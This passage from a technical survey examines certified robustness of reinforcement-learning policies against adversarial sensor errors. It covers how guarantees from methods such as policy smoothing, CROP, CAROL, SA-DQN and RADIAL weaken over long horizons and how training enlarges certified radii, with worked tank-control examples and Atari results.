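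Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. They trained the policies against errors of up to 0.05 or 0.075 in the ℓ∞ norm but calculated the bounds for errors of only 1/255, or about 0.004. Even for these smaller errors, CAROL could not give a good bound for Ant once the horizon reached 10 of the 1,000 steps in a full episode, or for HalfCheetah once it reached 20.

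CAROL's policies still had consistently better bounds than policies trained with two robust methods that consider one step at a time. To make the comparison fair, Yang and colleagues evaluated all the policies with the same five separately trained models of each robot. Under an actual attack with errors up to the size used in training, CAROL's Ant policy earned an average total reward of 5,362, compared with 406 for the same base algorithm without robust training. On Walker2d, one of the competing methods earned 4,444, compared with CAROL's 3,774.

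Yang and colleagues also repeated the calculation with the margin for model error set to zero. The bounds improved, and Walker2d's stayed useful over longer horizons, but the pattern changed little. Much of the looseness comes from the growth of the boxes, so a more accurate model alone would not solve the problem.

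## How the guarantees weaken as the episode gets longer

Trees of trajectories and boxes of states become unmanageable as the horizon grows. The formula in Kumar and colleagues' theorem, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), has no term for the number of steps, but B is an error budget for the whole episode. An instrument that can be wrong by ε in one second can be wrong by ε again in the next, so a guarantee for it needs a budget that grows with the running time.

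### The square-root law

Suppose the error at each step has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε. Over H steps, the squares add up to at most Hε², so the total budget is

B = ε√H,

and the certified probability of a good outcome is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

The table assumes that an undisturbed run succeeds with probability 0.99 and that ε is 0.05σ. If σ is 0.1, that is an error of 0.005, or half a percent of the instrument's span. The last column shows the largest ε/σ, equal to 1.045/√H, that keeps the certified probability at 0.90.

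| Steps | Tank's running time | Certified probability at ε/σ = 0.05 | Largest ε/σ that keeps 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 min 40 s | 0.97 | 0.104 |
| 1,000 | 16 min 40 s | 0.77 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 2 h 47 min | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 86,400 | 1 day | almost 0 | 0.0036 |

A run that lasts 100 times as long can tolerate only a tenth of the error. If ε limits each of the tank's three readings separately, the permitted error shrinks by another factor of √3.

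The table overstates the guarantees for long runs because it keeps p at 0.99 however long the run lasts. If there is an independent 1% chance of failure without an attack in every 100 seconds, the certified probability is 0.39 after 1,000 steps and less than one in ten million after 10,000. Some failures without an attack are unavoidable because Gaussian noise has no upper limit. With a σ of 0.1, the noise alone would carry the tank above 0.80 about once every three weeks.

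Adding more noise can offset a longer episode only up to a point, because σ has to grow in proportion to √H to keep ε√H/σ constant. Lengthening the episode from 100 steps to 10,000 would require raising σ from 0.1 to 1.0, the full span of the instrument, which would make the readings useless.

Converting ε into a total budget also covers attacks that a per-step bound forbids, such as putting the whole budget into one reading. But some plants reach the limit even under a per-step bound. Suppose a pump adds a chemical to a batch in proportion to each noisy reading, and too large a total dose spoils the batch. After H readings, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of σ√H, while a constant error of ε has added εH. The attack has therefore shifted the total by ε√H/σ standard deviations, the most the formula allows. The theorem has to cover this pump, which doesn't correct earlier mistakes,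 as well as the tank, whose policy does.

The certified average reward falls more slowly than the table suggests, because an error can affect only later rewards. By second t, an attacker with a per-step bound of ε has used a budget of at most ε√t, so we can apply the theorem to each second with that smaller budget. If the level is within its limits with probability 0.99 at every second of an undisturbed run, the certified average is 98% of the maximum reward over 100 steps, 88% over 1,000 and 26% over 10,000.

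The guarantee weakens much faster with ℓ1 budgets, which Li and colleagues also certify, because per-step errors with an ℓ1 norm of ε can add up to εH rather than ε√H. Under their ℓ1 certificate, at an ε/σ of 0.05, an attacker can lower a probability by 0.99 after only 100 steps. An operator with a per-step ℓ1 limit would do better to treat it as an ℓ2 limit of the same size, which gives the 0.97 in the table.

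### A full game of Pong

Kumar and colleagues ran into this problem with Pong. For one round, which takes about 100 steps, their certificate guarantees the noise-injected agent more reward than an ordinary agent earned under an actual attack. They could not obtain a useful certificate for a full game, which continues until one player has 21 goals and so lasts between 21 and 41 rounds.

Their explanation is that the proof allows for a game in which one error spoils every later reward, whereas rounds of Pong are only loosely connected. A new round keeps the ball's momentum and the paddles' positions, but not the ball's position, so an error in one round has little effect on the rest of the game.

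The same mismatch appears in the amount of noise. An attacker who needs a budget of b to win one round needs about b√n to win n rounds, or 4.6b for 21 rounds. Certifying the agent against that budget takes 4.6 times as much noise on every reading, but a longer game doesn't make the agent more tolerant of noise.

The statistical method may also have contributed. For the full game, Kumar and colleagues used the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, whose wide margin can reduce the certified budget by more than 1σ.

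### The limits of sampled episodes and action radii

CROP's percentile bound relies on a percentile of the clean reward that gets lower as the horizon grows. Once that percentile falls below the worst sampled episode, there is no certificate. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the bound can certify the median only if

ε ≤ 3.43σ/√H.

The largest certifiable ε is 0.34σ at 100 steps, 0.15σ at the 500 steps used in CROP's Atari tests, and 0.034σ at 10,000. Wu and colleagues consider this limit large enough in most cases. Running 100 times as many episodes raises it by only about a third. Keeping the same ε when episodes are twice as long takes nearly 500 times as many of them.

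They also state that their theorems apply to infinite horizons. But without discounting, ε√H grows without limit, so neither the percentile bound nor the expectation bound gives a useful guarantee for an endless run.

A proof that no action changes during an episode depends on the smallest action-certificate radius along the trajectory. Adding steps can't raise that minimum and may lower it, even though the formula for each radius doesn't contain √H. For the tank, starting from 0.76, the minimum reaches zero after five seconds.

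In a repetitive task, the minimum radius may level off after one complete cycle, because further similar cycles should lower it very little. Wu and colleagues found that the radius in Pong follows a cycle of about 80 frames. It is small when the ball has just set off towards the opponent, and it grows rapidly as the ball approaches the agent's paddle.

### Certifying short windows and combining them

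Wu and colleagues suggest extending their action certificate from one step to several consecutive steps. One could similarly certify rewards over short windows and combine the results. If we divide a 10,000-second run into 100 windows of 100 seconds, then at an ε/σ of 0.05 the attacker's budget is 0.5σ within each window, compared with 5σ for the whole run.

The windows' guarantees can be combined only if each window starts in a state that its certificate covers. The operator has to choose a set of starting states and show that, from every state in the set, the level is likely to stay within its limits during the window and return to the set by the end. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues can then bound the probability that both happen under attack. It also covers an adaptive attacker, who knows everything that happened in earlier windows but not the noise still to come.

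A *union bound* adds up the windows' failure probabilities, so a 90% guarantee over 100 windows allows each window at most a 0.1% chance of failure under attack. To meet that limit, the policy's chance of failure without an attack must be at most 1 in 6,000 per window. A single certificate for all 10,000 seconds would require that chance to be at most 1 in 6 billion. Showing the per-window rate with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 simulated windows without a failure from each starting state, compared with about 18 billion complete runs for the single certificate.

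Failures still accumulate over time, but the requirement rises slowly. A year contains about 315,000 such windows, and a 90% guarantee would need a clean failure probability of at most 1 in 47 million in each window. This is 5.5 standard deviations, compared with 3.6 for the 10,000-second run. With a single certificate for the whole year, the attack alone would subtract 281 standard deviations.

Joining the windows is the difficult part. A guarantee based on windows sampled from one starting state doesn't cover other starting states, and the attacker influences where the next window starts. Sampling starting states from undisturbed runs is therefore not enough. Without noise, an attacker needs a budget of about 0.15 to drive the tank past its limit from a starting state of 0.76, but only 0.11 from 0.79.

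A policy with memory also carries old errors and noise from one segment of the episode into the next, so the starting set for the next segment would have to include the contents of the memory as well as the state of the plant. For example, the Pong agent of Kumar and colleagues acts on four frames, and one of their cartpole agents acts on five.

Sometimes no starting set is good enough. With a σ of 0.1, the noise makes the tank's level vary widely around 0.75. Any band wide enough that the level leaves it rarely enough extends so close to the 0.80 limit that the noise could easily push a tank over it from the band's upper edge. With a σ of 0.02, a band from 0.73 to 0.77 would work for the 10,000-second run, but an ε/σ of 0.05 would then cover errors of only up to 0.001.

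A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no reward certificate for false readings that combines windows in this way or holds regardless of the horizon. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), which presents a method of training policies for larger certified radii, assumes a finite horizon and a single budget for all steps. Li and colleagues make the same assumptions.

### Resets and discounting

Resetting the plant to the same starting state every 100 steps makes each window a new episode, which solves the problem of the joins between windows. The windows' certified average rewards can then be added without a union bound. If Pong reset completely after each round, an agent that won 99% of undisturbed 100-step rounds would be certified to win 97% on average at an ε/σ of 0.05, however many rounds it played.

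But an attacker must not be able to prevent the reset. In the machine-maintenance task of Li and colleagues, a repair always returns the machine to a like-new condition, at a cost of 2, or 5 if the machine is in its worst condition. The policy uses its readings to decide when to repair, so an attacker could delay the repair by making the machine look healthier. For the tank, a timer and a separate float switch could restore the level to 0.50 without using the corrupted readings, but this would interrupt normal operation.

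A discount factor of γ gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. Kumar and colleagues use this to justify approximating an endless task with a finite one. If γ is 0.99, the tank's total reward can't exceed 100, and all the rewards after about 460 steps add less than 1 in total. Applying the theorem to each second separately gives a certified average total of about 97 for an endless run at an ε/σ of 0.05.

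This figure is a poor guide to long operation, because the reward at 1,000 seconds has a weight of only 0.00004 and an overflow then would hardly affect the total. The certified probability that the tank is within its limits at that moment is still 0.77. Discounting therefore can't extend the guarantee for an operator who cares as much about tomorrow as about the next minute.

### Using the plant's stability

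A plant that corrects its own deviations can have a guarantee with no time limit. The proof needs a *forward-invariant set*, a set of states that the plant never leaves under any permitted error. Checking one step is enough, because if every permitted reading at every state in the set leads to a next state in the set, the same is true at every later step.

For the tank's trained policy, without added noise, the whole range from 0.20 to 0.80 is such a set. The level rises by 0.002 per second with the pump on low, so the pump must be off whenever the level is above 0.798. It turns off at any reading of 0.75 or more, so an error of up to 0.048 in the level reading can't keep it running there. Near the bottom of the range, the pump runs on high, and no error of that size can turn it off. If the flow readings are correct, the policy therefore earns its full reward every second, indefinitely. The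 permitted error is almost ten times 0.005, the error for which the noise-based certificate falls to 0.004 in under three hours.

Finding such a set for a neural network requires more work. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to verify one with a program based on linear relaxation and branch and bound. The method uses a function V that measures how far the plant is from its target. Suppose V shrinks by at least a fraction κ at each step, apart from what a disturbance adds. If the disturbance adds at most κρ per step and V starts no greater than ρ, V never exceeds ρ.

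When sensor errors are at most 0.01, the tank's corrective valve controller meets this condition with V as the size of the deviation, κ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01. A sensor error can count as a disturbance if the model gives the policy the true state plus the error.

Many physical controllers need a guarantee of this kind. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) considers a network that steers a drone every half second. The goal is to prove that, from any starting state, the drone eventually comes close to its target path and stays there. The proof must cover an infinite horizon, which many standard benchmarks for verification tools do not require.

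*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) approximates the largest set of states from which some choice of control inputs can keep a plant within its limits forever. No policy can do this from a state outside the set, and a policy that acts on false readings may also fail from many states inside it, because it may choose the wrong input. A certificate against sensor errors therefore has to identify a set of states that the plant never leaves under the policy itself, even with those errors.

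Invariance also requires a reliable model of the plant and a firm bound on the errors. Gaussian sensor errors will eventually exceed any finite ε, and the proof doesn't cover what happens afterwards. The noise in a noise-injected policy causes the same problem. With σ = 0.1 and a true level of 0.80, the tank's noise-injected policy would choose low 31% of the time even without an attack, which would raise the level above its limit.

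## Training policies for larger certified radii

The certificates described so far apply to a policy after training, but how much they can prove depends on how it was trained. In the Atari tests of *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, ordinary networks had no certified actions for pixel errors of up to 1/255. Networks trained with a bound in their objective had 47.5% to 100% of their actions certified, depending on the game.

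### Why ordinary training leaves nothing to certify

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. A deep Q-network, or DQN, learns Q-values by reducing

(r + γ × the highest Q-value at the next reading − Q(s, a))²,

where r is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor. This loss checks the network's estimates only at readings that occurred during training. It might push the value of "off" towards 98 at a tank level of 0.76, but it doesn't limit how wildly the value can swing between that reading and the next one in the data.

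A policy's certified radius can be small for two reasons. The network may be vulnerable to attack, like the Pong policy whose score fell from +21 to −21. Its weights may also make the bounds too loose to certify an action even where no attack exists. Fixing the first problem does not by itself fix the second. One of Zhang and colleagues' Pong agents withstood their attack, but none of its actions could be certified.

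### SA-DQN

The bounds on a network's output are themselves formulas in its weights. The procedure that reduces the ordinary loss can therefore tighten the bounds too, if the loss includes them. *SA-DQN*, the state-adversarial version of DQN, adds this penalty for each reading s:

max(the largest value of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*), −c).

Here a\* is the action the network scores highest at s, a is any other action, and ŝ is any reading within ε of s. The first term is the largest lead another action can have over a\* within that range. If it is negative, a\* scores highest throughout the range, so reducing the penalty makes a\* easier to certify. The constant c switches the penalty off once a\* leads by at least c throughout the range, so that the penalty no longer interferes with fitting the rewards.

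Finding the largest lead exactly would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues approximated it in two ways. Repeated gradient steps find a lead no larger than the true maximum, while linear relaxation gives an upper bound, which a certificate requires. The Pong agent without certified actions was trained with the gradient method. The agent trained with linear relaxation withstood the attack equally well, and 100% of its actions were certified.

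### RADIAL

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen et al., 2020) criticizes SA-DQN's fixed margin. SA-DQN requires the best action's estimated value to lead by 1 even when two actions are almost equally good, so the network has to exaggerate the difference between them. In one episode of Freeway, the SA-DQN network consistently overestimated future reward.

Their method, *RADIAL*, minimizes

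κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × adversarial loss,

where κ lies between 0 and 1. For deep Q-networks, the adversarial loss compares the action taken, a, with every other action y and adds up

D × max(0, upper bound on Q(y) − lower bound on Q(a) + D/2).

D is the amount by which a's Q-value exceeds y's at the correct reading, or zero if a's Q-value is not larger. The bounds come from interval bound propagation.

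Suppose the tank's network values off at 98, low at 96 and high at 60, so the policy chooses off. Over the range of readings, off is worth at least 96.5, low at most 97.5 and high at most 80. For low, D is 2, the margin is 1 and the loss is 2 × (97.5 − 96.5 + 1) = 4. For high, D is 38, the margin is 19 and the loss is 38 × (80 − 96.5 + 19) = 95. The bounds already rule out high, but it still incurs a loss because the margin is proportional to D. Training therefore puts the most weight on keeping the value of high, the disastrous action, far below that of off, and allows some confusion between off and low.

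Clean reward depends heavily on the size of the margin. In RoadRunner, a chase game, Oikarinen and colleagues obtained a clean reward of 20,385 with a margin of a quarter of D, 44,495 with half, and 4,870 with three quarters. The policy trained with the largest margin also earned exactly 4,870 under every attack they tried, and they think it had collapsed into some simple behaviour. A policy that ignores its observations is unaffected by errors in them, and it would reduce the adversarial loss to zero.

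### Raising ε gradually

That collapse is also a risk at the start of training, when the bounds on an ordinary network are very wide and a constant output is an easy way to shrink them. Training therefore starts with ε at zero, where RADIAL's adversarial loss is also zero, and ε is raised slowly. For Atari, Oikarinen and colleagues started from a network that had already had 6 million steps of ordinary training. They trained it for another 4.5 million steps with κ = 0.8, raising ε from 0 to 1/255 over the first 4 million.

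Image classifiers also need ε to be raised gradually during training. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original interval method of Gowal and colleagues raised ε over hundreds of passes through the training data while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the bound. Later work shortened this schedule with better initial network weights and extra penalties.

### Results on Atari

The table gives the 2020 results of Oikarinen and colleagues, averaged over 20 runs. The attack and the certificates both allow errors of up to 1/255 in every pixel of every frame.

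| Game | Training | Clean reward | Reward under attack | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Ordinary | 21.0 | −21.0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4% |
| Freeway | Ordinary | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 99.8% |
| BankHeist | Ordinary | 1,326 | 30 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 97.6% |
| | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 98.1% |
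| RoadRunner | Ordinary | 43,390 | 0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 60.2% |
| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 99.4% |

Zhang and colleagues reported that 47.5% of SA-DQN's actions on RoadRunner were certified. RADIAL took about 17 hours to train, including the ordinary training, compared with 35 hours for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

A high share of certified actions doesn't guarantee a high reward. To test this, Oikarinen and colleagues made the agent take, at each frame, the action with the lowest Q-value among those the bounds could not rule out. SA-DQN's reward on RoadRunner fell to 0, although it was 44,300 under the ordinary attack. RADIAL's Pong agent still scored 21, despite having fewer certified actions than SA-DQN's.

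This *greedy worst-case reward* follows only one of the possible trajectories, so it is not a certificate. Oikarinen and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search over the first 80 frames of Freeway. At two of the five error sizes, it was higher than the true worst-case reward in 3 of 40 episodes.

The shares in the table were calculated from frames of the recorded games. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common name "certified defense" for this kind of training because it proves nothing about unchecked inputs. A tank operator who wants an action certificate still has to calculate the bounds for each new reading.

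### Continuous actions

For continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues adapted PPO, a widely used training method in which the network outputs an average action and the policy draws the actual one from a bell curve around it. *SA-PPO* adds a penalty on how far the average can move. With a single action, the penalty at each reading is

½ × the largest value of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / variance,

where μ is the average action. In the miniature network that sets the tank's valve, correct readings give an opening of 0.30. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the true penalty is 2, linear relaxation gives 3.1 and intervals give 8. Training with looser bounds therefore penalizes movements of the valve that can't happen.

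The penalty comes from a theorem that limits the reward an attack can remove. The limit is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance, multiplied by

2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest reward per step.

For the tank with a γ of 0.99, the multiplier is about 19,800, while the total discounted reward is at most 100. The theorem is therefore informative only if an attack changes the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. The theorem gives a reason to penalize such changes, but its bound is far too loose to certify reward.

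Zhang and colleagues tested SA-PPO on three simulated robots. Each cell shows the clean reward and then the lowest reward under five attacks.

| Robot | ε | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO with search | SA-PPO with relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 / 733 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

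The search version did better under attack on all three robots, but only the relaxation version trains the bound that a certificate would use. Just adding attacks to ordinary training worked badly. When the agent was attacked during half of the training steps, Hopper's reward was only 174 even when tested without attacks.

RADIAL's overlap loss needs a separate output for each action, so Oikarinen and colleagues used a different loss for PPO. It uses the lowest probability the policy could give an action under attack if the action turned out better than expected, and the highest if it turned out worse. Their Walker2d agent scored 4,475 under errors of up to 0.075, compared with 3,264 for SA-PPO. But they tested with an attack that only tries to change the action as much as possible. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the relaxation-trained Hopper agent scored 3,443 under that attack and 1,236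 under a stronger one.

### Training for smoothed policies

A smoothed policy's certificate doesn't use bounds on the network, so the goal of training is instead for the network to choose good actions from noisy observations. For a DQN, the usual method adds independently drawn noise to the current and next observations in the loss, with the same σ as in operation.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* argues that this is not enough, because the loss never refers to the certified radius. Under policy smoothing, the radius for a target reward normally comes from a numerical search, which training can't differentiate. CAMP replaces it with a formula. For a total reward between 0 and 100, the average stays at or above the target for any total budget up to

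σ × [Φ⁻¹(average/100) − Φ⁻¹(target/100)],

where "average" is the noise-injected policy's average reward without an attack. If the target is 90, a policy that averages 95 has a radius of 0.36σ, and one that averages 99 has a radius of 1.04σ. A few more good episodes can therefore almost triple the radius.

To turn this into something a network can learn step by step, CAMP considers the radius of each action. As in CROP, this radius grows with the gap between the two highest averaged Q-values. The training loss is

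λ × max(0, η − gap),

where the gap is measured at one noisy reading, η is the gap required and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Adding this penalty directly to the DQN loss made the network overestimate its Q-values. CAMP therefore trains two networks. A reference network learns ordinary Q-values from noisy readings. The main network learns to imitate the reference network's ranking of actions while widening the gaps between its own Q-values. Training also uses the reference network to check that the top-ranked action is the better one, so that it doesn't reinforce mistakes.

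Widening the gaps between Q-values improves the certificate only if it leads the policy to choose better actions from noisy observations. Doubling every Q-value, for example, doubles every gap but changes no action, so the policy's rewards and certificate stay the same. In tasks with discrete actions, CAMP at best doubled the baselines' certified average reward. That could still be a small absolute gain if the baselines' reward was very low.

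Earlier smoothed agents had low clean reward, so Sun and colleagues trained agents specifically for use with smoothing. Their Freeway agent matched the clean score of the ordinary agent that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2020, so smoothing does not have to reduce clean reward in that game.

### Risk-averse training

Li and colleagues change only the training objective, keeping the noise and the network the same. They train policies to maximize the exponential utility and set the training β separately from the β used in the certificate. As they made the training β more negative, the certified bounds rose at first, then fell because the policies became too cautious. This happened whether the certificate covered the average reward or a risk-averse score.

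Three hypothetical tank policies show why this can happen. The first earns 100 in 95% of noisy episodes and nothing in the rest. Its clean average is 95, but its certified average against a budget of σ is only 74. The second earns 90 in all 10,000 sampled episodes, and its certified average is about 89. The third is more cautious still and always earns 60, so it can't be certified above 60. The second policy's caution removes the rare failures that an attacker could make common, while the third's extra caution only lowers its reward.

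Li and colleagues incorrectly describe their work as the first effort to improve the certificates of reinforcement-learning policies rather than calculate them. CAMP, which appeared in January 2025 and which their literature review does not discuss, trains for the same kind of certificate, a lower bound on the reward of a noise-injected policy under a total ℓ2 budget. Earlier, CAROL (2023) trained policies for better reward bounds using boxes of states, and SA-DQN and RADIAL (both 2020) increased the share of certified actions. Li and colleagues' use of risk aversion to raise the bounds appears to be new, but the gains at the largest budgets still need an independent check.

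### Clean reward against certified performance

Most of these comparisons use one setting per method, which can be misleading. Kaulen and colleagues tuned interval-based training methods for image classifiers over the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. The result is a *Pareto front*, the set of settings for which neither measure can improve without making the other worse. Many published settings were poorly tuned. With proper tuning, recent progress was much smaller than originally claimed, particularly for larger errors, and no method was best everywhere.

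The Atari results have the same weakness. On Freeway, SA-DQN certifies slightly more actions and RADIAL gets a higher clean reward, so neither is better on both measures. On RoadRunner, changing RADIAL's margin moved its clean reward by almost 40,000, far more than the difference between RADIAL and SA-DQN. A fair ranking would need a Pareto front for each method.

Part of the tradeoff between reward without an attack and reward under attack is inherent in the problem. Zhang and colleagues describe a task with three states and two actions in which the attacker can report any state as any other. The policy that is best without an attack earns a discounted total of 100, but it earns 0 under attack because the attacker can always make it choose the wrong action. A policy that chooses at random earns 50 in both cases. The example involves no neural network or bound, so better bounds could not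 remove this tradeoff.

Another part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the interval bounds. Mao and colleagues show that, for a network with two layers of weights and no activation functions, these bounds are exact only when every path from a given input to a given output pushes the output in the same direction. Training with interval bounds moves networks towards this condition, which restricts what they can compute and lowers their clean accuracy.

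The miniature network from the section on output bounds breaks the condition, because x1 raises the difference in Q-values through h1 and lowers it through h2. Suppose training removes x1 from h2 and changes the constant, so that h2 becomes ReLU(x2 − 0.1). The outputs at the correct readings stay the same. With an ε of 0.1, the interval bound rises from −0.10 to 0 and is now exact, but the true minimum falls from 0.10 to 0, so the network is easier to attack despite its better bound. Mao and colleagues likewise find that tight interval bounds are not generally necessary for robustness.

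Tighter bounds don't automatically improve training, because they can make the loss harder to minimize. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced intervals with a method that adds linear relaxation, RADIAL's clean reward on RoadRunner fell from 44,495 to 35,240. The best image classifiers are trained with a compromise, either bounding only a small box around a damaging input found by search or mixing the interval loss with the loss at such an input. The training loss then no longer covers every permitted error, which is acceptable because a slower, sound method such as branch and bound checks the finished network.

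At an error of 1/255 on Atari, there is little trade-off between robustness and clean reward, since RADIAL's clean rewards are close to those of ordinary training or slightly higher. Training for larger errors is harder. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022), which builds on RADIAL, points out that interval bounds are informative only for small ε, which limits the robustness such training can achieve.

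Training cannot make the theorem of Kumar and colleagues any tighter for noise-injected policies, so it can raise the guarantee only by improving the rewards the policy earns under its own noise. If that noise hides information the task requires, training cannot recover it from a single observation.

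## How large the certified radii are, in sensor units

A certified radius is a distance between two lists of readings, so the error it allows in a single instrument depends on the norm, the number of readings and their units. The main measurements for smoothed policies come from three sets of experiments, which present certified radii and rewards mainly as curves. The sample sizes and noise levels set upper limits on those curves, and these limits are easy to convert into sensor units.

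### Nine methods compared

Wu and colleagues tested nine methods. They used published networks for ordinary training, RADIAL and the two versions of SA-DQN, one using linear relaxation and the other gradient steps. The other five methods were training with Gaussian noise, training under attack, a variant of training under attack that focuses on the worst returns, a network with random noise in its weights, and CARRL. CARRL needs bounds on the network's output, so they ran it only on cartpole and Highway, which have few inputs. Highway is a driving simulation in which the policy reads a 5 × 5 table of vehicle positions and speeds and chooses whether to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on.

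For the Atari games, action radii were measured over ten episodes of 500 steps. In Freeway, RADIAL had the largest radii at every noise level σ up to 1.0. Raising σ also enlarged the radii of both SA-DQN versions, but it hardly helped policies trained ordinarily, with Gaussian noise or under attack. Above 1.0, the order began to change, as the radii of SA-DQN with gradient steps grew fastest and RADIAL's shrank slightly.

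In Pong, where the useful σ is only 0.01 to 0.03, SA-DQN with linear relaxation had the largest action radii. Freeway policies had larger radii overall than Pong policies, and had large radii at more of their steps.

The reward certificates gave a similar ranking. RADIAL led in Freeway under both the percentile bound and the tree search. In Pong, the two SA-DQN versions each led at a different σ under the percentile bound, and the linear-relaxation version led under the tree search. SA-DQN and RADIAL were trained against small errors in every pixel and were not designed for smoothing, so their lead suggests that such training also helps with a different kind of certificate.

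The large radii in Freeway call for some caution. Some policies tolerated a σ of 4.0, which is four times the full brightness range of a pixel. Averaging over 10,000 noisy copies may let a network pick out the traffic through that much noise, or the policy may hardly need the image. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent could solve a deterministic Atari game by memorizing a winning sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. They ruled this out by using a version of the games that randomly disturbs the agent's actions. But Wu and colleagues fixed the random seed, as their tree search requires.

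### Tests of whole-episode certificates

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on four tasks. Their cartpole agent receives four readings per step for up to 200 steps. Their Mountain Car agent receives two readings per step, position and velocity, for up to 999 steps, and its action is continuous. Pong and Freeway use greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels. A round of Pong takes about 100 steps, and they stopped each Freeway game after 250 steps.

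In cartpole and one-round Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average reward exceeded an undefended agent's reward under an actual attack. The paper makes no such claim for Freeway or Mountain Car. It also compares a cartpole agent that sees only the latest set of four readings with one that sees the last five sets. The latest set already describes the cart and pole completely. Without smoothing, the agent with five sets was much more vulnerable, which the paper attributes to its having 20 inputs instead of four. This is a reason to leave out readings that a plant's policy does not need.

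Mu and colleagues repeated the cartpole and Freeway comparisons at 99% confidence. They suggest that their method's lead over policy smoothing shrinks at larger σ because rewards vary more and sample averages become less accurate. They found CROP's expectation bound much weaker than either method's. They tuned the parameter of their divergence to get the best certificate. If they used the same episodes to tune the parameter and to compute the final bound, the real confidence is somewhat below 99%.

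With 10,000 noisy episodes, a sound method at 99% confidence cannot guarantee half of the full reward for a total budget above 3.31σ, even if every episode earns the full reward. Any curve that shows this guarantee at a larger budget contains an error.

### The ceilings that the samples impose

The table gives similar ceilings at 95% confidence for the tests by Wu and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, calculated rather than read from the papers' plots. For actions, the ceiling assumes that the best action's averaged Q-value is at the top of the permitted range and every other action's is at the bottom. For average reward, it assumes that every sampled episode earned the full reward. All radii are in the ℓ2 norm. The last column assumes the error is spread equally over all readings and, for a total budget, over all steps.

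| Guarantee at the ceiling | Task | Readings per step | Steps | Highest radius | Equal error in every reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action (per-step bound) | Pong, Freeway | 7,056 | 1 | 2.25σ | 0.027σ |
| | Highway | 25 | 1 | 2.25σ | 0.45σ |
| | Cartpole | 4 | 1 | 2.25σ | 1.1σ |
| Median reward at least the worst clean sample (per-step bound) | Pong, Freeway | 7,056 | 500 | 0.15σ | 0.0018σ |
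| | Highway | 25 | 30 | 0.63σ | 0.13σ |
| | Cartpole | 4 | 200 | 0.24σ | 0.12σ |
| Average at least half the full reward (total budget) | Pong, one round | 7,056 | About 100 | 3.4σ | 0.0041σ |
| | Freeway | 7,056 | 250 | 3.4σ | 0.0026σ |
| | Cartpole | 4 | 200 | 3.1σ | 0.11σ |
| | Mountain Car | 2 | 999 | 3.4σ | 0.077σ |

Wu and colleagues describe their Atari states as colour images of 210 × 160 pixels, or 100,800 numbers. The table uses the smaller grey images for both sets of tests. With the colour images, the equal errors in the rows for actions and median reward would be 3.8 times smaller.

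For Pong, the largest useful σ is 0.03, which limits any action radius to at most 0.068. That is an error of 17 grey levels (out of 255) in a single pixel, or a fifth of a grey level in every pixel. The median reward over 500 steps can be certified only up to a radius of 0.0046 per step, little more than one grey level in one pixel of each frame. For Freeway, with a σ of 1.0, these limits are 33 times higher, so an action could be certified to stay the same even if every pixel were wrong by nearly seven grey levels.

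The tree search's certified radius does not shrink by a factor of √H, so its guarantees can extend up to an ε of 2.25σ at each of the 200 steps it covered in the Atari games. At that horizon, the percentile bound's guarantees extend only to 0.24σ.

Wu and colleagues left the four cartpole readings in their original units and used the same σ for all of them, up to 0.1. In the standard cartpole program, the angle is in radians and the episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees. For the angle, a σ of 0.1 is 5.7 degrees, nearly half that limit. For the cart's position, it is only 4% of the distance the cart may travel from the centre. If the attacker corrupts only the angle, the largest error that can be certified for the median reward of a full episode is 1.4 degrees per step.

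The certified reward falls quickly near these ceilings. With 10,000 perfect episodes, policy smoothing guarantees 67% of the full reward for a budget of 3σ, 28% for 4σ and 6% for 5σ. *CAMP in the Odyssey* calls this drop an obstacle to using policy smoothing in practice. It also notes that the certified reward is much lower than what the same agent earns without noise.

### From one radius to many sensors

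If every one of d readings is wrong by e, the ℓ2 norm of the error is e√d. An ℓ2 radius of r therefore covers an error of only r/√d in every reading at once. For a radius of 0.1, this gives:

- 0.058, or 5.8% of span, for the tank's three instruments
- 0.014, or 1.4% of span, for a plant with 50 sensors
- 0.0012, or 0.3 of a grey level, for an image of 84 × 84 pixels

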